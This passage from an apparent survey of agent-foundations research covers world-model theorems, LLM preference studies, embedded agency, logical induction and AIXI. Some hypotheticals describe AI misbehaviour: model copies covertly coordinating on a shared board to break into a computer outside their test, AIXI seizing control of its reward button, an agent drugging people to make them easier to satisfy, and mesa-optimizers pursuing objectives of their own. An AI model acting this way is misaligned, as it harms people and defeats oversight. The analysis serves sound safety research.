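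MEG also treats the thermostat differently from Kenton's definition. If the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, a thermostat that always responds correctly scores 0.69 for the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, the same as the perfect mouse. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the world as it is, while Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if the world worked differently. People who worry about how an AI system will act in unfamiliar situations need to answer the second question, but the first is easier to measure.

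Neither captures everything people mean by agency. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and derives four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A thermostat with a perfect MEG score would rank low on at least goal complexity and generality.

### What every sufficiently general agent has to know

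Definitions are more useful if they lead to results. Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, prove one that holds for any sufficiently capable agent, however people built or trained it. Such an agent must have learned a world model, in the sense that someone who can observe its choices can work out how its environment behaves. They make the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other and always has at least two actions to choose from.
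- In each state s, action a leads to each possible next state s′ with a fixed probability P. These probabilities don't change over time or depend on what happened earlier.
- People can give the agent goals made up of steps that it must complete in order, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, and then immediately turn on the dishwasher". A goal can also offer a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
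- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy is deterministic, so it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent has a utility function or coherent preferences. They assume only that it is competent, which people can measure. They then show that an observer can estimate every probability P from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

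√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.068 |
| 0.3 | 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.0068 |
| 0.3 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.0047 |

The error shrinks as the agent masters longer goals, even if it often fails at them. But in the last row the possible error is almost five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be highly competent without knowing about rare events, which is a problem if some of those events are catastrophic.

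The proof works by giving the agent choices. Imagine a robot that has to push a heavy door ten times. Each push has a 30% chance of opening the door, but the observer doesn't know this. Before it starts, the robot must press one of two buttons. Pressing red means it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and pressing green means it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. When r is 2, red has a 38% chance of success and green has 62%, so a perfect robot presses green. When r is 3, red has 65% and green has 35%, so it presses red. The observer asks about every r from 0 to 10 and sees the robot switch at 3, which suggests that the door opens about 3 times in 10. The observer needs to see only which button the robot presses.

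An imperfect robot may switch in a slightly different place. If δ is 0.4, it only has to achieve 60% of the best possible chance. It could then press red when r is 2, because red's 38% chance is just over 60% of the best possible 62%. It couldn't press red when r is 1, because red would then have only a 15% chance. The observer learns that the switch belongs near 2 or 3. With more pushes, the uncertainty shrinks relative to the total number of pushes.

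Richens and colleagues also show that this doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is best but not by how much, so its choices reveal nothing certain about the probabilities. An agent needs a world model only when it pursues goals that take several steps.

This improves on the good regulator theorem of 1970, often summarized as the claim that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem shows only that a certain kind of controller must act deterministically. Even a controller that does the same thing in every state would qualify as a "model".

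### Testing and extending the theorem

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average error ranged from 0.171 with the least experience and goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with the most experience and the deepest goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumptions, but the method still worked well on average.

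These agents were built to learn an explicit world model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model that is known to be there. It does not show that agents without one will acquire it. The agents' own ignorance also limited how accurate the recovery could be. For agents with only 500 steps of experience, testing on goals of depth 600 instead of 50 reduced the average error just from 0.157 to 0.155.

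*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence by studying agents that learn without an explicit world model. Such an agent learns Q-values, which estimate how much reward it will eventually get if it takes a given action in a given state. Q-values contain information about where actions lead. Suppose an action can lead to one state worth 10 or another worth 2, and its Q-value is 6. If p is the probability of the first state, then 10p + 2(1 − p) = 6, so p is 0.5. With three possible next states, one equation isn't enough, but an agent trained on several goals has separate Q-values for each goal, which provide more equations.

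In one experiment, Letcher and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on only four goals, all about its position. They extracted a world model from its Q-values and used only this model to train new policies for reaching particular speeds. These policies were close to optimal. The researchers also found that agents that performed better had more accurate world models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This fits Soares's view that the same knowledge can serve very different goals, although here the researchers, rather than the agent, put the knowledge to a new use. The method requires access to the agent's Q-values, which language models generally don't have.

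*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state of the world and to agents that choose partly at random. For random choices, δ has to be below one half, because a robot that tosses a coin to pick a button always has at least half the better button's chance of working, even if it knows nothing about the door. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem needs far fewer kinds of goals.

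Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent meets the original conditions. They prove that a suboptimal agent that looks only at the current state and its goal cannot keep its failure rate below a fixed limit for goals of every depth. For example, an agent that loses 1% of its chance of success at each of 500 steps ends with less than 1% of that chance. They therefore give guarantees for single pieces of the world model, based on goals that depend only on one particular transition. Their procedure needs the true probability as an input, so people can use it to check whether an agent understands a part of the world they already understand, but not to learn about the rest. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that if an agent is competent on a certain range of tasks, its policy must encode a model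 of the actions those tasks involve.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), shows that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. If a lamp and a fan always come on together when someone presses a switch, an agent can plan without knowing whether the lamp triggers the fan or the fan triggers the lamp. It needs to know this only once somebody removes the lamp. Kenton and colleagues also require an agent to adapt when the effects of its actions change.

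All these theorems are about knowledge. They don't show that an agent uses its world model to plan, and they don't reveal its goals, since the observer has to know the goal to interpret the choice. A world model that researchers could in principle reconstruct from behaviour may also be hard to find in practice. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes today's language model agents as having only partial world models, spread across prompts, weights, tools and other software, which makes them hard to inspect or update. Still, the theorems give agent foundations a mathematical conclusion about trained systems that researchers can test, which the field often lacks.

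### Preferences of language models

Researchers have also tested whether language models have coherent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked many models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving somebody's life. They put each question several times and in both orders, since a model that always picks the first option regardless of its content has no real preference. They then fitted a utility function with some randomness. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

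Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difference in average utility is 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This function fitted larger and more capable models better. These models also had fewer of the circular preferences that make a money pump possible. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers do. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted utilities to work out how models trade off outcomes, with some disturbing results. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States.

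Others doubt that such answers reveal stable preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the cultural values that researchers attribute to language models and found that the results varied a great deal with the format of the question, so small changes in method could lead to different conclusions. If an exchange rate between lives depends on the wording, it may describe how a model answers one questionnaire better than it describes anything the model pursues.

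The two findings are compatible. A model can give consistent answers to questions in one format and different but equally consistent answers in another. Each set of answers would fit a utility function, and a trader who stuck to one format couldn't money-pump the model, though a trader who could switch between formats might. A fair test would therefore mix different wordings of the same choice and count circular preferences across all of them.

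Coherent answers also don't show that a model acts on them. A model trained on human writing would learn that people value a life more than a mug, even if it had no goals of its own. Mazeika and colleagues tried to address this by asking open-ended questions that didn't list the options, and found that the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This still tests what models write, and a stronger test would give a model tools and a long task, predict its actions from its stated preferences, and compare those predictions with ones based only on its instructions. MEG would be a natural way to score the comparison.

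### Copies, models and groups

All these definitions assume people know which system they are talking about. Suppose a developer runs hundreds of copies of one model in a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. The copies find a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and most of them join in breaking into a computer outside the test. The agent could be each copy, the model they share, or the group.

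*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) gives a reason to treat each copy, rather than the model, as the agent. A language model alone is stateless, meaning it turns an input into an output and retains nothing. An agent runs such a model in a continuing loop of observing, reasoning and acting, and builds up a memory. On this view, each of the hundreds of copies is an agent, and the weights they run on are not. Some copies stay out of the attack, which also counts against treating the model as a single agent with a single plan.

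But the model helps explain what the copies have in common. If their willingness to break rules comes from training, developers have to change the training, since stopping one copy leaves the tendency in all the others. Kenton and colleagues' point about creation processes applies here, because the training process may respond to the effects of the copies' behaviour even if no copy does.

Philosophers have long discussed whether groups can be agents, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention ant colonies and corporate boards as examples. MEG can show how the answer depends on where one draws the boundary. Suppose two copies want to attack two servers. They use a message board to make sure they pick different ones, and they toss a coin to decide who takes which. To someone who studies either copy without the messages, its choice looks random, and it scores 0 for the goal of covering both servers.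 Together, the copies have four possible combinations of choices, and they always choose one of the two that cover both servers. The best prediction from the goal gives each of those two a probability of one half, against one quarter for a random guess, so the pair scores ln(1/2) − ln(1/4) ≈ 0.69.

An observer who takes the messages into account can explain the same result by what each copy does individually, because the second copy reads which server the first has chosen and takes the other. A high score for the group therefore doesn't prove that the group has a goal beyond those of its members. In the imagined break-in, each copy could have the same aim on its own, since they all run on the same weights and face the same test.

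Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests an experiment. In a sealed simulation, researchers could block the route some copies are using and see whether others take over the work, then repeat the test with the message board switched off. If the copies still adapt without the board, each is pursuing the goal on its own. If only the connected copies adapt, anyone trying to predict or stop the attack has to treat the group as an agent, even if every decision takes place inside a copy.

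## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

Kenton, MacDermott and their colleagues define agency from the point of view of an observer who stands outside the system and knows where the system ends and the world begins. An agent making a decision can't stand outside its world, because any complete description of that world would include the agent and the decision it is about to make. Demski and Garrabrant explain the resulting difficulties by comparing such an agent with AIXI, an idealized agent that is not embedded in its world.

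### AIXI, the agent outside its world

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what the environment is, so it uses Solomonoff induction to weigh every program that could be producing these signals. Each program q that fits what AIXI has seen gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. AIXI then evaluates every possible plan:

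value of a plan = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total reward the plan earns if q is the environment)

AIXI takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12 bits, so that the shorter one has four times the weight. Plan A earns 5 if the shorter program is the environment and 0 if the longer one is. Plan B earns 3 in the first case and 10 in the second. Plan A's weighted total is 4 × 5 + 0 = 20 and plan B's is 4 × 3 + 10 = 22, so AIXI chooses plan B.

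No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to check and no general way to tell which will ever produce an output. Demski and Garrabrant don't mind this, since a theory can explain practical systems even if nobody can run it. They feel they understand how an agent like AIXI works, and want to understand embedded agents equally well. But AIXI succeeds by being far bigger than its environment, with a complete model of the true environment among its hypotheses. An embedded agent can't have such a model, because the agent is part of the world and the model would have to contain a complete model of the agent.

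AIXI predicts well even if the true environment is not one of its hypotheses. If something happens to which a forecaster gave a probability of 1/8, the forecaster loses 3 bits, since 1/8 is 2 to the power of −3. However long AIXI makes predictions, its total loss is at most about 1,000 bits more than that of any forecaster that can be written as a 1,000-bit program. But the known guarantees about AIXI's actions require the true environment to be one of its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an environment that contains a second AIXI, where this requirement isn't met. AIXI considers only environments that a program can at least approximate in a certain way, and AIXI itself is too complex to be approximated in that way, so all of the first AIXI's hypotheses are wrong.

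### The five-and-ten problem

The difficulties for decision theory start with a choice that should be trivial. An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. The agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its world, and it makes decisions by looking for proofs:

- The world pays 5 dollars if the agent takes the five and 10 dollars if it takes the ten.
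- The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
- If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

Demski and Garrabrant show that this agent always takes the five if it searches for long enough, even though it looks certain to take the ten. The reason is a statement we can call P: "if I take the five, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten, I get 0 dollars".

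P seems false, but in formal logic "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Anything of the form "if I take the ten, then …" is therefore true of an agent that doesn't take the ten. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and, since 5 is more than 0, takes the five.
2. The world then pays 5 dollars, so the first half of P is true. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
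3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this itself, because the reasoning uses only the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, it follows that P is provable.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

According to Löb's theorem, from 1955, even a reliable system of logic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can also prove P itself. Suppose ordinary arithmetic could prove that if "1 = 2" is provable, then 1 = 2. Since arithmetic also proves that 1 is not 2, it could then prove that "1 = 2" is not provable, and so that arithmetic contains no contradiction. But Kurt Gödel had already shown that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can prove a harmless-looking conditional of this form, so it can also prove P.

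None of these steps contains a mistake. The agent also will not learn from experience, because it never takes the ten and so never sees what it would have received.

A less biased agent might look for any proofs about the results of its actions, starting with the shortest, and then take the better option. In this simple world, it finds the sensible proof first and takes the ten. But suppose someone rewrites the world's code in a more complicated way that has the same effect. The sensible proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

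Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If the agent is certain to take the five, the probability of any result given that it takes the ten is 0/0. Assuming that the agent is never completely certain, since its hardware may fail, avoids the division by zero but can still lead to bad reasoning. For example, a robot that always turns left may keep doing so for the bad reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and a damaged robot would get into trouble.

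Another option is to force the agent to occasionally try each action at random. This usually works, but Demski and Garrabrant describe an exception in which an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its code. A single random theft might be profitable, because the interviewer couldn't predict it. An agent that learned from this to steal regularly would never get the job.

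Others in an agent's world can often predict it in this way, for instance because they are copies of it. In another of their examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob wants to be accurate and is good at predicting Alice. Alice loses nothing when she shows a low card. But if she shows every low card, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, p is always 1/2 and she loses only 25 cents.

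An agent that follows updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, gets the better result because it does what would have seemed wisest before it saw the card. This requires its earlier self to be able to foresee every situation, which is impossible for an agent much smaller than its world.

People easily choose the ten-dollar bill, and Demski and Garrabrant don't expect intelligent machines to take the five. For them, the puzzle shows that nobody can formally define what it means for an embedded agent to ask what would happen if it acted differently. Someone outside the problem can easily answer by running the world's program once with each action, but that person has already separated the agent from the world. Developers often make the same separation by giving a real system a fixed list of actions, so the puzzle doesn't stop those systems from working. The separation helps less when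 hundreds of copies of one model act in the same environment, because each copy's decision is also evidence about what the others will do.

### Successors, subsystems and beliefs

Löb's theorem also makes robust delegation difficult. Suppose an agent wants to hand its work to a more capable successor that acts only on what it can prove. To trust the successor, the agent would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same system of logic, Löb's theorem implies that the agent can do this only for statements it can already prove. But an agent that trusts its future self without reason may never get anything done. If it has to press a button once, on any day it likes, it can leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself, which will do the same. Researchers have found ways around both problems only for limited kinds of agents, such as ones that aim for a result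 above some threshold.

Even a trustworthy successor needs the right goal. If people reward AIXI by pressing a button, it will try to take control of the button. Hiding the button in a well-defended box doesn't help as long as the agent wants a high reading from the box. Daniel Dewey suggested that the agent should instead use the box to judge the predicted results of its plans. The current box then gives a low score to any plan to tamper with it. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that this removes the incentive to tamper. But somebody still has to give the box the right standards. If the agent learns these from people, it might drug those people to make them easier to satisfy.

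Quantilization, one proposal for handling imperfect standards, limits how hard the agent optimizes. The agent starts from a set of actions that people trust on average, keeps the fraction f that the standards rate highest, and picks one of these at random. If the standards overrate the trusted actions by c points on average, they overrate the chosen one by at most c/f points on average. When c is 0.1, this limit is 1 point if the agent chooses from the top 10% and 10 points if it chooses from the top 1%. Nobody has a general way to find the trusted set, and a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to build successors that also quantilize.

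Subsystem alignment concerns optimizers that arise inside an agent or a training process. Suppose a program searches for a system that is good at making pizza. It might find one that searches for ways to knead dough and chop ingredients, because in training these activities led to pizza. Such a system is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that searches for ways to reach an objective of its own. The difference between its objective and making pizza may not matter in training, but once conditions change, a capable mesa-optimizer could keep pursuing its objective even when doing so no longer leads to pizza.

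The puzzle for embedded world-models concerns logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π and might reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. But if it is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so the laws of probability require a reasoner to be equally certain of both. They allow no doubt about anything that follows from what a reasoner knows, so they can't describe a reasoner with limited time.

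The reasoner could start with rough probabilities and update them whenever somebody proves a theorem. But a computer can't assign probabilities that agree with every theorem of arithmetic, so none of the reasoner's hypotheses would be correct. Demski and Garrabrant warn that its beliefs could swing back and forth forever.

### Logical induction

Logical induction is the strongest mathematical result of this research. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an automatic prover that publishes more theorems every day, and a reasoner that must assign probabilities to mathematical sentences before the prover gets to them.

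Each probability serves as a price. A share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that gives a sentence 70% has to buy and sell shares in it at 70 cents. The traders are programs that see all the prices so far, including today's, and decide what to buy or sell. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

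Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares by considering every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. Each labelling gives the trader a possible net worth. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth never falls below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

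For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and the prover publishes the sentence on day 10. A trader buys one share every day:

| Day | Paid so far | Lowest possible value of the shares | Lowest possible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $4.50 | $0 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | $5 | $10 | $5 |
| 100 | $50 | $100 | $50 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | $500 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so this reasoner is not a logical inductor.

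A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither is provable on its own. Ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents cost $5, and together they are worth at least $10. In a market that paid out only when someone proved a sentence, these shares would be worthless. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* explains that such a market would predict only what is provable. Logical inductors can give sensible probabilities to unprovable sentences too.

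The logical induction criterion weakens the requirement used in the money pump argument, the classical argument for the laws of probability. That argument requires that no series of bets is certain to lose the reasoner money. A reasoner can be sure of meeting this requirement only if it knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Logical inductors can lose some money, but no efficient trader can keep taking it forever at limited risk.

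### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. It first combines the efficient traders into one large trader, the trading firm. The firm starts with a single trader and takes on another each day. It runs each trader in many versions with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on, and shrinks any trade that could make a version lose more than its budget. It also multiplies the trades of the kth trader's version with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The firm's total loss can therefore never exceed

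Σ b × 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars

where the sum covers all traders and budgets. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.

Each day, the algorithm works out how many shares the firm would buy or sell at every possible set of prices. It then looks for prices at which the firm's trades on day n would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences are true. Over all days, the firm gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. The firm can't exploit the market, so no efficient trader can.

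A simplified example with two traders and one sentence shows how this works. At a price of p dollars, trader A wants to buy 10 × (0.9 − p) shares and trader B wants to buy 10 × (0.3 − p), where a negative number means selling. The firm multiplies A's trades by 1/4 and B's by 1/8, so in total it wants to buy

2.5 × (0.9 − p) + 1.25 × (0.3 − p) = 2.625 − 3.75p

At a price of 70 cents, the firm's net trade is zero. After the scaling, A buys half a share and B sells half a share, so the firm as a whole neither gains nor loses. If the sentence turns out to be true, A gains 15 cents and B loses 15 cents. If B keeps making such mistakes, it runs out of money, and prices depend more on A. If the firm wanted to buy shares in a sentence at every price below 1 dollar, the algorithm would set the price at 1 dollar, where buyers can't gain anything.

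Suitable prices always exist because traders must respond to prices gradually. Without this rule, a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. At any price below 50 cents the sentence is true and traders should buy it, but at 50 cents or more it is false and they should sell. When traders have to switch gradually from buying to selling, there is a price close to 50 cents at which they stop trading. For a similar sentence about 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it will be on.

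### What logical inductors learn, and what it costs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many properties of logical inductors, mostly by showing how a trader could get rich if the property failed.

| Property | Example | How a trader would profit otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Every price settles down eventually | The price of a conjecture can't swing between 40 and 60 cents forever | Buy at 40 cents, sell at 60 and repeat |
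| In the long run, prices obey the laws of probability | A sentence and its negation come to cost 1 dollar together | Buy both if they cost less, sell both if they cost more |
| Prices reflect patterns before the prover confirms them | Theorems that follow a simple pattern become expensive early | Buy the next theorem while it is cheap, wait for the proof and repeat |
| If no better pattern is available, prices reflect frequencies | "The nth digit of π is a 7" costs about 10 cents for large n | Buy such sentences whenever they cost much less, since about one in ten pays out |

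A logical inductor's most impressive ability is learning patterns before they can be proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The only way to prove it for a particular number n is to run the program on n, which takes until day 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is day 1,048,576. A logical inductor eventually learns the pattern, and from then on it is nearly certain by day n that the output for n is 0, 1 or 2. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims after checking enough of them, even when he couldn't prove the later ones.

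Logical inductors also learn to trust their own future beliefs. Roughly speaking, if a logical inductor conditions on later giving a sentence a probability of at least 95%, it already gives the sentence a probability of at least 95%. The exception is paradoxical sentences about its own future probabilities, which it may later get wrong.

The algorithm is impractical because it finds the day's prices by trying one list of prices after another and checking each against every way the sentences could be true or false. With 50 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible lists and about 10¹⁵ combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" but don't specify it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders.

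The guarantees also don't include a deadline. The price of any provable sentence will eventually get close to 1 dollar, but no program can calculate how long this takes. People could use such a program to find out whether any given sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible. There is also no way to focus a logical inductor on one question, such as a particular conjecture.

Logical induction still made its subject much clearer. Since at least 1950, people had been listing properties that good reasoning about mathematics should have, but it was uncertain whether one method could have them all. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a single criterion implies most of the properties on their list, and that a program can satisfy it. They also showed that a reasoner can have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox. People can now settle such questions by proof, which is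 the kind of progress deconfusion research aims for.

But logical induction doesn't explain how an embedded agent should act. Once a logical inductor is certain it will take the five-dollar bill, it gets no evidence about what would happen if it took the ten. Its beliefs about taking the ten could remain absurd, because no trader would make money by correcting them.

### Putting AIXI into its world

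The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this version joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the actual rewards falls towards zero. For ordinary AIXI, this probability always stays above some fixed positive number. Joint AIXI does worse because it weights its hypotheses partly by how well they predict its own actions, so a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the actions correctly even if it is wrong about the rewards.

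This result is weaker than it may seem because it lets an adversary choose the actions. No computer program could produce the action sequences that cause the failure, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one itself.

The failure also depends on whether AIXI's probabilities for the next signal add up to 1. They can add up to less because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Rescaling corrects this by turning 0.6 and 0.2, for example, into 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter show that with rescaling, joint AIXI learns to predict every computable deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. They don't know whether this is also true of environments that involve chance.

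They think more highly of reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers developed in 2015. An ordinary program can't always predict another by running it, because two programs that try to run each other will never finish. Reflective AIXI relies on an imaginary device, a reflective oracle, that answers questions about programs that can use the same device. If a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, it answers at random. Similarly, two rock-paper-scissors players who can predict each other perfectly have no consistent way to play unless they choose at random. With a reflective oracle, an agent can include others like itself among its hypotheses. A computer can approximate the oracle increasingly well over time, but reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, so it's unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself.

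### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with worlds that are too complicated for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe fully. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains this rule with bets on a ball from an urn. If an agent knows only that between 30% and 70% of the balls are red, a bet that pays $100 for a red ball is worth $30 to it, and so is a bet that pays $100 for any other colour. An ordinary Bayesian who considers red and not-red equally likely would value each bet at $50. The cautious agent may therefore refuse both bets at $40 each if it considers them separately, even though buying both would guarantee a profit of $20.

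This lets a hypothesis describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. In Wyeth and Hutter's simple environment, for example, it could specify that every reward equals the action before it, without predicting the actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. The advantage claimed in its title is only for the worst case, which the decision rule is meant to improve, so it doesn't show that such agents would do better on average.

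### AIXI and safety in 2026

Some researchers use AIXI to study safety directly. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that learns the way AIXI does but believes it could receive a terrible reward of −L, though it never has. Because it considers so many hypotheses, it can't rule out that something entirely new will lead to this reward from then on. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, it lets a mentor act instead. Suppose the agent expects a value of 1 if all goes well and sees a 1% chance that something new will lead to −L. If L is 100, its expected value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 and it goes ahead. If L is 300, its expected value is 0.99 − 3 = −2.01 and it defers to the mentor.

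The paper proves that, despite its caution, the agent defers to the mentor for safety only a limited number of times. The agent also occasionally lets the mentor act so that it can learn, for at most on the order of T^(2/3) log T of the first T steps. As a share of all steps, this limit falls by a factor of about seven between a million and a billion steps. The agent therefore ends up acting almost entirely on its own.

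This mathematically addresses one part of robust delegation, because the agent has its own reason to let someone else decide. But it depends on a mentor whose actions are safe. No computer can run the agent exactly, since it considers as many hypotheses as AIXI does.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers AIXI the best current theory of machine intelligence at its limit, and uses it to argue that no fundamental theoretical obstacle prevents today's methods from leading to superintelligence. Recent research shows that AIXI's predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, which makes AIXI more like systems built around a trained predictor. But *From AGI to ASI* also notes that current models still struggle with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning, and that AIXI theory is not the main driver of modern AI development.

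## The objection that the theory does not describe trained networks

Developers build AI systems by training neural networks, not by approximating AIXI or a logical inductor. Critics of agent foundations argue that the theory doesn't describe what this training produces. Their objection can rest on several different claims. There may be no precise theory of rational thought to find, or only a rough one that is too far removed from real systems to help with them. A precise theory might exist but be impractical to apply. Or a theory that has to fit every possible agent may assume so little that hardly anything useful follows from it.

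### Momentum and fitness

In 2018, Richard Ngo called belief in a precise theory "realism about rationality". According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, a realist thinks that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like biological fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, so if two balls collide and stick together, physicists can calculate exactly how they will move from their masses and velocities, whatever the balls are made of. Biologists need the concept of fitness just as much, but they can't calculate an animal's fitness from a short equation, because it depends on the animal's whole body, all its genes and its environment.

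Ngo doubted that intelligence was like momentum. Human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest imitation of them so far. Although people cope with many situations they never evolved for, which suggests that their intelligence follows some general principle, rats also thrive in cities, and a rat's fitness is no easier to write down as a result. Rice and Manheim cite a similar intuition from Paul Christiano, that the details of good reasoning are probably "messy". If so, a system that reasons well might rely on thousands of rules of thumb with no short theory behind them.

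Abram Demski accepts much of this. Rice and Manheim quote him as doubting that there is "a true rationality out there in the world", and he thinks rationality is more like biological fitness than momentum. He still thinks researchers should want a theory of rationality. Biologists can't write down an animal's fitness, yet the theory of evolution explained why living things have the features they do and why so many resemble one another. Demski would like to explain the similarities between intelligent systems in the same way.

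Ngo later wrote that the main disagreement was about how much the limiting case of unlimited intelligence can teach people about the AGI systems they worry about. He has since moved a long way towards the view he once criticized, and now thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics more like physics.

His change of mind doesn't settle the matter, but newer results are also some evidence that there is something general to find. Google DeepMind's theorem about world models applies to any sufficiently competent agent, and a utility function fits the answers of larger language models better than those of smaller ones. Neither result is nearly as exact as a law of physics. So far, the evidence fits Demski's comparison with evolution better than the comparison with momentum.

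### Long chains of inference

Rohin Shah's objection applies even if Demski is right. Shah points out that people build complicated things in layers, and that they can ignore the details of a lower layer only if it almost always behaves as they expect. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can rely on getting the sum, but in C the programmer has to remember that adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 may produce a negative number. Every such exception makes it harder to build more layers, especially for large groups, whose members have to tell one another about all the exceptions.

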